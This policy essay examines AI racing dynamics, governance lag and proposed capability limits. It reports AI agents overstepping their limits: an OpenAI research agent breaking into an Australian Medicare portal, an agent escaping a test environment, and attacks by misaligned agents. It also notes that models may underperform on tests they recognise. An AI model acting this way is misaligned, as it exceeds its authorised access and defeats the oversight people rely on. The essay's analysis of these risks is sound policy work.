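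Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team knows it will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by taking extra risk. In the two-team example, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, and the overall risk is 50%.

If every team's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind. Suppose the leader is 0.5 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team can overtake by dropping its own safety just below 0.1. That would give it almost a 10% chance of success, which it prefers to letting its rival win. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety to 0.5, and the second team can then win only by taking a risk that isn't worth it.

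This table applies the formulas with µ = 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but full information is sometimes slightly safer than partial information. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, with µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak.

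### The assumptions behind the results

In the model, the teams choose their safety levels once, and one of them wins everything. Real AI companies release new models every few months, and second place can still be very profitable. They can also learn from small accidents, face lawsuits and obey regulators, none of which is in the model. These differences probably make the real race less dangerous. But if the first company to automate AI research gained a lead that nobody could close, the race would look much more like the model.

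Enmity also depends on how bad a team thinks a disaster would be. If a company would lose ten times as much from human extinction as from a rival's success, compared with winning itself, its enmity is only 0.1. Even five such teams would take full precautions if none knew its own capability. A dangerous race between them would therefore need another explanation, such as knowledge of their own capabilities, a belief that precautions don't help much, or a belief that a disaster is unlikely.

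Some officials may see losing the AI race as nearly as bad as extinction. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and worry that governments could accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

### A race between the United States and China

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that if the United States races China to superintelligence, it could lose the race, it could start a war, or humanity could lose control of the AI.

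AI could lead to war by making military power harder to judge. Governments can count missiles, but they have no good way to measure an AI system's military value, so both sides might expect to win. A race could also lead them to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which makes the existing dispute over the island more dangerous.

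A government might even attack first to stop a rival from getting superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed country would be extremely risky. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

The third risk, losing control, is new. A race leaves less time for alignment research and takes money and people away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. If developers disagree about whether a system is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everybody.

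Rendall and colleagues don't think China is bent on racing yet. They see much less secrecy than around nuclear weapons, and China doesn't obviously talk or act in public as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. The United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. It has loosened its chip export controls several times, for example to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

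Public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme. But if China isn't racing, American policies that assume it is could persuade it to start.

### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and a careful developer with a long lead can slow down at the most dangerous point without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024. He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead to use part of its lead to work on alignment, and then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. He also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence could last indefinitely.

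The model partly supports him. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives total safety. However, this assumes the lead comes from luck or skill. A country that gets ahead by neglecting safety may already have lost the safety benefit of being ahead.

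Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China to accept American dominance without a war, and the American government to want to use its lead to improve safety. They doubt that the Trump administration wants to. An American monopoly could also help a dictator come to power within the United States.

Lifland (2026) offers a more cautious version in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China. He would restart only if that failed and China was determined to race regardless, and he would then go as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead.

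This seems better than racing from the start, because it tests whether China will cooperate before assuming that it won't. But the pause could use up much of the lead if the negotiations went badly.

### What developers say about competition

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned that AI could soon start improving faster than people can understand or control. It said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

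The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress. It doesn't ask anybody to slow down yet, which probably made it easier to sign. But it is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the competitive pressure in the model. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

A developer's safety policy can explicitly depend on what its rivals do. In its 2025 policy, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

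A rival's weak safeguards give a developer some reason to relax its own safeguards against misuse. If terrorists can already get dangerous help from the rival's model, blocking the same help in the developer's model prevents less harm. This reasoning is much weaker for misalignment, because a second misaligned system is another chance for something to go wrong.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he became convinced that year that safety work needed more time, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, though a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the problem from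 them.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has since begun working with such evaluators.

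### Fourteen days

In November, Anthropic also began waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on a Reuters report.

Anthropic is willing to wait two weeks on its own, while its chief executive thinks everybody should wait two or three months. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters, though part of it may have other causes, since the company calls the 14-day rule an experiment and a first small step.

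Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly small. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic will train six more generations of models before the danger becomes extreme. Six waits of 14 days, one per generation, add up to 12 weeks, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

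Even these totals are probably too high. Researchers could use the previous model during each wait, so the wait would delay the next model by less than the full 14 or 90 days.

### Shared limits on capability

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that all the leading companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

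Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But they leave out the hardest parts of any agreement between rivals, which are where to set the limit, who would check that companies obeyed it and what would happen to one that didn't.

OpenAI favours measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. A pretrained model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Suppose the correct words in three places get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The "loss" for each word is the number of times you would have to halve 1 to get its probability, so the losses are 1, 2 and 3. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average loss, which here is 2² = 4. This means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as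 if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a *minimum* perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of data, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's scores even though they give competitors a clearer picture of its progress.

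In the racing model, that kind of openness can increase the risk. The increase is small if the companies already know their own capabilities, and openness reduces the risk when there is less enmity between them. The model also leaves out Pachocki's purpose, which is to make an agreement possible through openness.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied four days after the OpenAI proposal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's scores too and offered to collaborate. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he has three objections to using it as a limit:

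- It misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, teaches them to solve science problems and write code, and the score doesn't depend on it.
- Companies could easily game it. One way might be to choose test text that a model predicts badly, so that the model looked less capable than it was.
- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since they could make models stronger that way without reaching the limit.

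The last objection seems the most serious. Researchers already suspect that rewarding agents for finishing tasks contributed to Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project. A limit that led companies to do more of this training could make their models more dangerous as agents, even if the models became worse at predicting text.

Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as combining loss with other measurements, which would reduce the problem. For example, companies could agree on a minimum perplexity and also test finished agents on long research tasks. Crossing either limit would require more safeguards. The agreement would be harder to get around, though companies would have more to argue about.

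### Could a lone developer fail too?

In the racing model, a team with no rivals chooses total safety, which always works, so it never causes a disaster. If nobody knew how to make AI more than 80% safe, even the most careful lone developer would cause a disaster one time in five.

This is roughly what MIRI fears, though it expects much worse odds. There is also evidence that developers can make serious mistakes without a race. Google and Anthropic both accidentally let training affect their models' written reasoning. Hurried staff may make more mistakes of this kind, but a company that isn't rushing could make them too.

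A developer can also hurry for reasons other than competition. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases has a good reason to build it quickly.

Competitive haste isn't necessary for an AI takeover, though it can make one more likely. It is much closer to necessary in the production web scenario, where people give up control because their competitors do.

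### Can competition make AI safer?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since having fewer teams usually reduces risk. In the two-team example, a merger removes the 25% chance of disaster. But if it also gives the merged project's leaders a 30% chance of seizing permanent power, and that outcome is as bad as the disaster, the merger increases the overall danger.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but concentration of power is a real danger, because if one project controlled the only superintelligence, nobody outside the project could easily resist its orders.

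Competition can also reward safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice.

Competition probably spreads safety practices best when they are easy to see and take little time or money. A developer can copy a rival's published safety report without falling behind, but it might lose the race if it delays for six months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that the company has more influence when it is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

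It therefore seems better to keep several developers and require all of them to meet the same safety standard. They could still compete on price and usefulness, and no single company would control the technology. But the standard would only be as effective as its enforcement, and agreement gets harder as more parties have to accept it.

### Agreements and liability

If the two teams with no information promised each other total safety, one that secretly lowered its safety level by 10 percentage points would raise its chance of building a successful AI only from 50% to 50.8%. That is about the most it could gain by cheating, so even a small penalty would deter it. With five teams, a cheat could raise its chance from 20% to at most 28%, by cutting safety by about a third. The more companies an agreement has to include, the more it needs outside checks and real penalties.

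AI capability is hard to check from outside a company. Evaluators inside the company could look at its training runs, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Evaluators can't inspect a project they don't know about, so an international agreement would probably also need to monitor computing power. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would accept enough monitoring, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

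Liability can reduce the temptation to cut safety even without an agreement. In the two-team example, suppose a team that causes a disaster must pay a third of what winning is worth to it. A team then loses at least as much as it gains by lowering safety from 1, so neither team does it. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability is therefore most useful for smaller, earlier accidents, especially if it makes companies fix problems that would later be catastrophic.

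### Chip controls

Export controls could slow China down and give American companies more time. Amodei wants to keep them while the United States seeks China's cooperation on safety, and he welcomed the two countries' new hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The aims of widening the lead and reducing enmity can conflict. In the racing model, a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 give the leader a safety level of 0.8. If chip controls widen the lead to 0.5 but also raise enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.5. Controls help only if the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm from the extra hostility, and if companies spend that time on safety. The controls would be easier to defend if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections.

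### Who could act

Companies can share safety research and admit evaluators now. They need governments' help with some other measures, because competition law limits what rivals may agree on and a voluntary agreement doesn't bind anyone who refuses to join. The United States has the most direct influence over its own companies. It has already encouraged companies, through the White House accord, to take steps similar to embedding evaluators. OpenAI has also called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder.

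The United States and China could start by cooperating on alignment research, since neither wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing a method that makes AI safer wouldn't require either country to trust the other or let inspectors in. Sharing might be harder if the method also made AI more useful, as better control over agents probably would.

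### Restraint that costs something

Companies have already accepted some delays. When an agent escaped from a test environment in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which Constantin quotes the company as saying came "at a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect it from theft, and said it wasn't responding to a specific security incident.

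These delays are evidence that competition doesn't make all restraint impossible. But they were short, and the companies chose the terms themselves. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its plans, so investors don't seem to have expected the restraint to cost much.

A harder test would come if a company promised not to pass some limit, and a rival then passed it and started taking the company's customers. If the company kept its promise for several months, and evaluators with full access confirmed that it wasn't secretly training a stronger model, that would be good evidence that a company can hold back under competition. If it instead decided at that point that the limit had always been too strict, competition would be the most likely reason.

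## Does governance lag behind AI, and how much does the lag matter?

A company gives up less by showing restraint when its rivals have to do the same, and governments can require this of all of them. But a requirement only helps if it is in place before the danger arises, and technology has often developed faster than the law.

### Two older ideas about timing

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the basic problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads.

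Collingridge concluded that governments should expect to be wrong, prefer decisions they can easily reverse, and look hard for signs of a mistake.

Lawyers write about a related "pacing problem", the subject of a 2011 book edited by the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues. This problem arises because lawmaking is slow. Faster lawmaking would solve it but not the Collingridge dilemma, in which lawmakers don't yet know enough about a technology to decide what the law should say.

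The same delay does more damage when a technology changes quickly. If new AI models arrive every four months, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to models six generations newer than the ones that prompted it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models. There is no stable scientific consensus that could replace those standards, which the paper attributes partly to the pace of change.

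### Why nobody can measure the gap directly

Sienicki and Sienicki express the pacing problem as G(t) = A(t) − C(t), where A is what AI systems can do and C is people's capacity to control them.

The subtraction only works, though, if the quantities have the same unit. If a researcher measured A as the number of hours of work in the tasks an agent can finish, and C as the percentage of hidden flaws that auditors find, one could not be subtracted from the other. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat the formula as shorthand until someone sets matching definitions for a particular assessment.

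Even measuring AI capability and human control in the same unit wouldn't settle whether control is falling behind. Suppose an agent can finish tasks that would take a person 10 hours, and reviewers can reliably check its work on tasks of up to 2 hours. A year later, the figures are 40 and 16. The difference has grown from 8 hours to 24, but the ratio has fallen from 5 to 2.5. Control is falling behind if the difference matters more for safety, and catching up if the ratio does.

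A single number could also hide the most important failures. Sienicki and Sienicki note that fairly limited AI can be hard to control if people use it on a large scale or connect it to important decisions. Delays are easier to measure than capacity, at least when somebody recorded who knew what and when.

### The Medicare breach, stage by stage

Governance lag has at least four stages: noticing a problem, agreeing that it needs a response, making a rule, and enforcing it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, which make it possible to date these stages in one case.

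Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

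| Stage | What happened | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI notices | Its security team had recorded the breach by August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| The government finds out | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10 | At least another 29 days |
| The government agrees on a response | Staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, and ministers announced their plans on November 10 | 61 days after the email |
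| A rule | The government plans AI safety legislation in 2027 | Unfinished |
| Enforcement | The planned regulator doesn't exist yet | Not started |

OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the breach might have stayed hidden for much longer.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. The company accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It also emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

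The government was slow too. The news took nine days to get from that inbox to the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia didn't ask OpenAI for details until September 22, twelve days after the email.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, looked into the reasons. The government had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks, but not for an AI system that broke in while doing research. Officials weren't sure how new the problem was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which calls the break-in "a new kind of cyber incident".

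A law requiring companies to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it would have cut about 26 days from the 83 that passed before the government heard anything. Better monitoring inside OpenAI could have cut up to 54. The biggest delay was probably technical, although debates about governance lag focus mostly on new legislation. This is a single case with minor direct effects, though, and delays in other incidents may have had other causes.

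### The rules in December 2026

| Place | Main measure | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | White House accord on safety teams, audits and internal controls | Voluntary, with deadlines of December 31 and January 31 |
| California | Large developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours | Due to start in January 2027 |
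| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess risks and report serious incidents | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| China | Rules on public generative AI services, with broader legislation planned | In force since 2023; no date for the broader law |
| Australia | A regulator, independent model checks and rapid incident reports | Legislation planned for 2027 |

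OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here refers to AI in general. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

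The accord had no dates until officials met the companies on December 3. By December 31, each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and that kind of access is what went wrong in Australia.

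Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the new accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. AI companies also made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023. Wang (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether they kept those promises and made recommendations about underspecified commitments and public transparency. The new accord is easier to check than a promise without dates, but its dates mostly show whether a company has started.

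California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but its definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in especially dangerous ways. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report a similar breach in California.

The EU's AI Act took more than five years to get from a proposal in April 2021 to the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring software, were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

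China acted faster on chatbots. Its interim rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. According to the news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026, that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. A government that doesn't need to negotiate with an independent parliament can shorten the rule-making stage, but the resulting rules may not deal with the right danger.

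### Early rules can fix the wrong thing

The European Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI mainly by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and negotiators had to add such rules to the bill. If the EU had passed the original version quickly, the law would have largely missed the most important AI systems. The early start still helped, because adding a chapter to an existing bill was easier than beginning again.

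Numerical thresholds can go out of date in a similar way. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic" risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, while California's law starts at 10²⁶. The tenfold difference suggests nobody knows where the danger begins. As developers learn to get more from the same computing power, dangerous models may fall below both thresholds.

Governments can also act without new statutes. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Courts have long asked whether a company should have foreseen a harm and taken reasonable care to prevent it, and they can ask the same about harm caused by an AI agent. Consumer protection law can also apply to a company that advertises its product as safer than it is. These laws have an advantage over detailed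 AI rules because judges can apply them to technology nobody had imagined when the laws were written.

Criminal law may be harder to extend to AI agents. Hacking offences usually require someone to have intended the unauthorised access, but the agent in Australia had been asked only to research medical spending. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. The government's review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

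The bigger limitation is that lawsuits mostly come after the damage, so they are little help against a harm that people can't reverse.

### Waiting for evidence of irreversible harm

As a made-up example, suppose a safety rule would cost $2 billion. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the danger is real and, if it is, a 20% chance that disaster strikes before clear evidence appears. Waiting for the evidence before adopting the rule then carries a 2% chance of disaster.

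If the disaster would do $50 billion of damage that people could later repair, waiting costs $1 billion on average, so it's better to wait. If the damage would be $1 trillion, waiting costs $20 billion on average, and the rule would be worth having even with only a one-in-four chance of working. The case for not waiting is stronger still for human extinction, since nobody would be left to use the evidence.

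But this argument can justify almost any rule if somebody imagines a large enough disaster. That is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan, who prefer resilience to most new restrictions, want stronger justification for measures against harms that haven't happened yet.

Collingridge's advice helps resolve part of this disagreement. A duty to report incidents imposes little burden, is easy to repeal, and produces the evidence both sides say they want. It makes sense even to someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is very low. A worldwide halt imposes a far greater burden, so justifying it requires a much higher estimate of the risk, or much more confidence that waiting would be fatal.

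PM&C describes incidents like the Medicare breach as "warnings months ago" that "are a reality now", so rogue agents are no longer a purely hypothetical problem. But small incidents don't guarantee that a catastrophic one would also come with a warning.

### Could a catastrophe happen without any lag?

The claim that governance lags behind AI can be tested if "lag" means that a capability is in use and no public body yet has the power to inspect or stop it. By that definition, there was at least a partial lag in June 2026. Australia had no power to inspect an agent inside OpenAI. The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and this agent broke out during that stage.

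A catastrophe could still happen even if every government had these powers. The US Federal Aviation Administration had the legal power to refuse to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but it left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own staff and approved the plane. After the first fatal crash, it misjudged the danger and let the plane keep flying. It grounded the plane only after a second crash, which brought the death toll to 346.

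A government could also cause a catastrophe. If a president used obedient AI to take permanent control of a country, a regulator that answered to that president would be no obstacle, however quickly it had received its powers.

Governance lag is a risk factor for an AI catastrophe, but one could happen without it. The lag probably matters most for dangers that build up through several smaller incidents, because a faster response to the first could prevent the next. It matters less if the first serious failure is irreversible, unless the government had the power to stop the system beforehand and a good reason to do so.

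### Noticing problems sooner

Developers can do the most about the first stage, because only they can see what their internal agents are doing. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had added monitoring so that staff could stop training immediately if a model went online in a way it wasn't supposed to. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents in Australia. PM&C recommends that the government consider requiring such reports within fixed time limits.

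The law has to define an incident broadly enough to cover not just injuries but also the near misses that regulators could learn from. A useful definition might include any case in which an agent enters a computer system without permission or interferes with its own monitoring.

Penalties also need care, because a company that expects a large fine for whatever it finds has less reason to look. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its old records. Aviation partly solves this problem by letting American pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation. An AI law could similarly punish late reports more heavily than prompt ones, while auditors checked that companies were searching for problems.

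Governments can fix their part of the delay with simple measures. In the Medicare case, an official contact who answers at any hour would have saved about a day and a half, and a rule about which agencies to tell could have saved several more days.

### Agreeing on what happened

Outside audits help with the second stage, because officials don't have to rely on the company's own account. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

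The accord has each company hire its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. A public body could choose the auditors instead and charge the companies for the work. It should also require the auditors to publish their main findings, with sensitive details removed.

Competent auditors may be scarce. When Australia announced its plans, the Australian Computer Society asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from, and how anyone would know they were good enough. Governments can start training and hiring auditors before the legislation passes.

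Researchers can help by working out what a good audit involves. Ziosi and colleagues divide the open problems in managing AI risk into those that lack scientific consensus, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it well. Governments can deal with the last kind without waiting for new science.

### Writing rules before they are needed

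Legislators can shorten the third stage by making rules that take effect when a model reaches a measured level of capability. A law could say, for example, that once a model can break into a well-defended test network without help, its developer must run it only in a sealed environment with live monitoring. The rule would place little burden on developers if models never got that far. If they did, legislators would already have agreed on the response.

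The trigger depends on honest measurement. A model that recognises a test might perform below its ability, and a company could avoid reaching the threshold by not testing thoroughly. Independent evaluators should therefore run the tests, and they should test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is a poor guide to danger but fairly easy to check. Legislators could also let a technical agency update the thresholds, and require a review of the rules every two years so that bad ones don't last.

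Rules like this should apply before a company uses a model internally, because a rule that applied only from public release would not have covered the Medicare agent.

Enforcement, the last stage, needs money and powers more than new ideas. Australia wants its regulator to penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton also promise national AI standards. A mid-sized country may struggle to enforce either against a company whose models and staff are mostly in the United States. PM&C recommends encouraging AI companies to do more research and training in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. Shared reporting rules across several countries would probably be more effective, because a company couldn't then treat one of them as too small to matter.

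### What a closing gap would look like

The Medicare case provides a rough starting point. The breach took up to 54 days to discover and at least 29 days to report, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. If governments published these three numbers for every serious incident, anyone could see whether they were falling. The total number of reported incidents would be a worse measure, because companies could raise it just by starting to look properly.

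Knowing how companies found each incident would also help. Live monitoring that catches most of them would be a clear improvement on finding them months later in old records. Auditors could test the monitoring by secretly staging harmless break-ins and counting how many the company noticed.

For the later stages, good evidence would be a rule that was already in force when the first model reached the capability it covered. Even better evidence would be a case in which a regulator or auditor delayed a profitable model against the company's wishes and the company complied.

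The accord will be a small early test of voluntary commitments. If, some months after January 31, the six companies have named their auditors and published what the auditors could examine and what they found, voluntary commitments will have shortened at least the second stage. If the companies can show only signed contracts by then, the case for making audits compulsory will be much stronger.

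## How the conditions combine, and what removing one would do

Companies hurry partly because no regulator is holding their rivals back, and their hurry leaves regulators less time to react. The other conditions affect each other in similar ways, so a change in one can ease or worsen the others.

### How one condition feeds another

Suppose a company hears that a rival will launch a new AI agent next month. It shortens its own tests, which makes it more likely to miss a flaw. It also lets its agent work for longer without asking for approval, because waiting for a person slows the agent down. Customers like the agent and pay more for it, so the next launch is worth more and both companies hurry more. Slow legislation lets this continue, since neither company can count on the law to stop the other. They can also spend some of the extra money on lobbying against new rules.

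Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety describe several chains of this kind. In one, a company in a race spends less on information security, its model leaks, and someone with bad intentions gets it. In another, a hurried research team with a poor safety culture mistakes a general improvement in capability for an improvement in safety. More capable AI then arrives sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control it. In a third, countries in a military race build deadlier and more autonomous weapons, so losing control of AI later would kill more people.

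These accounts are plausible but not based on measurement. Developers openly say that their rivals make it hard to slow down, but outsiders can't easily show that a particular flaw got through because a company shortened its tests.

The conditions can also weaken each other. For example, the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to discover the Medicare breach, and Australia is now planning a law in response. An accident can reduce both competitive haste and delays in governance if people find out about it while they still have time to react.

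*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* applies Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. According to this theory, minor failures in a complex system can interact and cause a catastrophe even when each part seems to be working as intended. For example, a small disruption to a very efficient global supply chain could spread until the whole chain collapsed. Inspecting the parts one at a time would miss this danger, so the paper recommends methods that examine how they interact.

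### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. The three philosophers describe four ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
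- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each of these is an imperfect layer of safety, and AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The standard for alignment is fairly low here, because an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would count as aligned.

The layers correspond only roughly to the four conditions. Unaligned capability means the technical plateau and alignment layers have both failed. Competitive haste is a large part of why a ban is difficult, since a developer that keeps going gets most of the reward while everyone shares the risk. Slow governance makes both a ban and oversight harder. Open-ended goals have no layer of their own, but they make alignment less likely.

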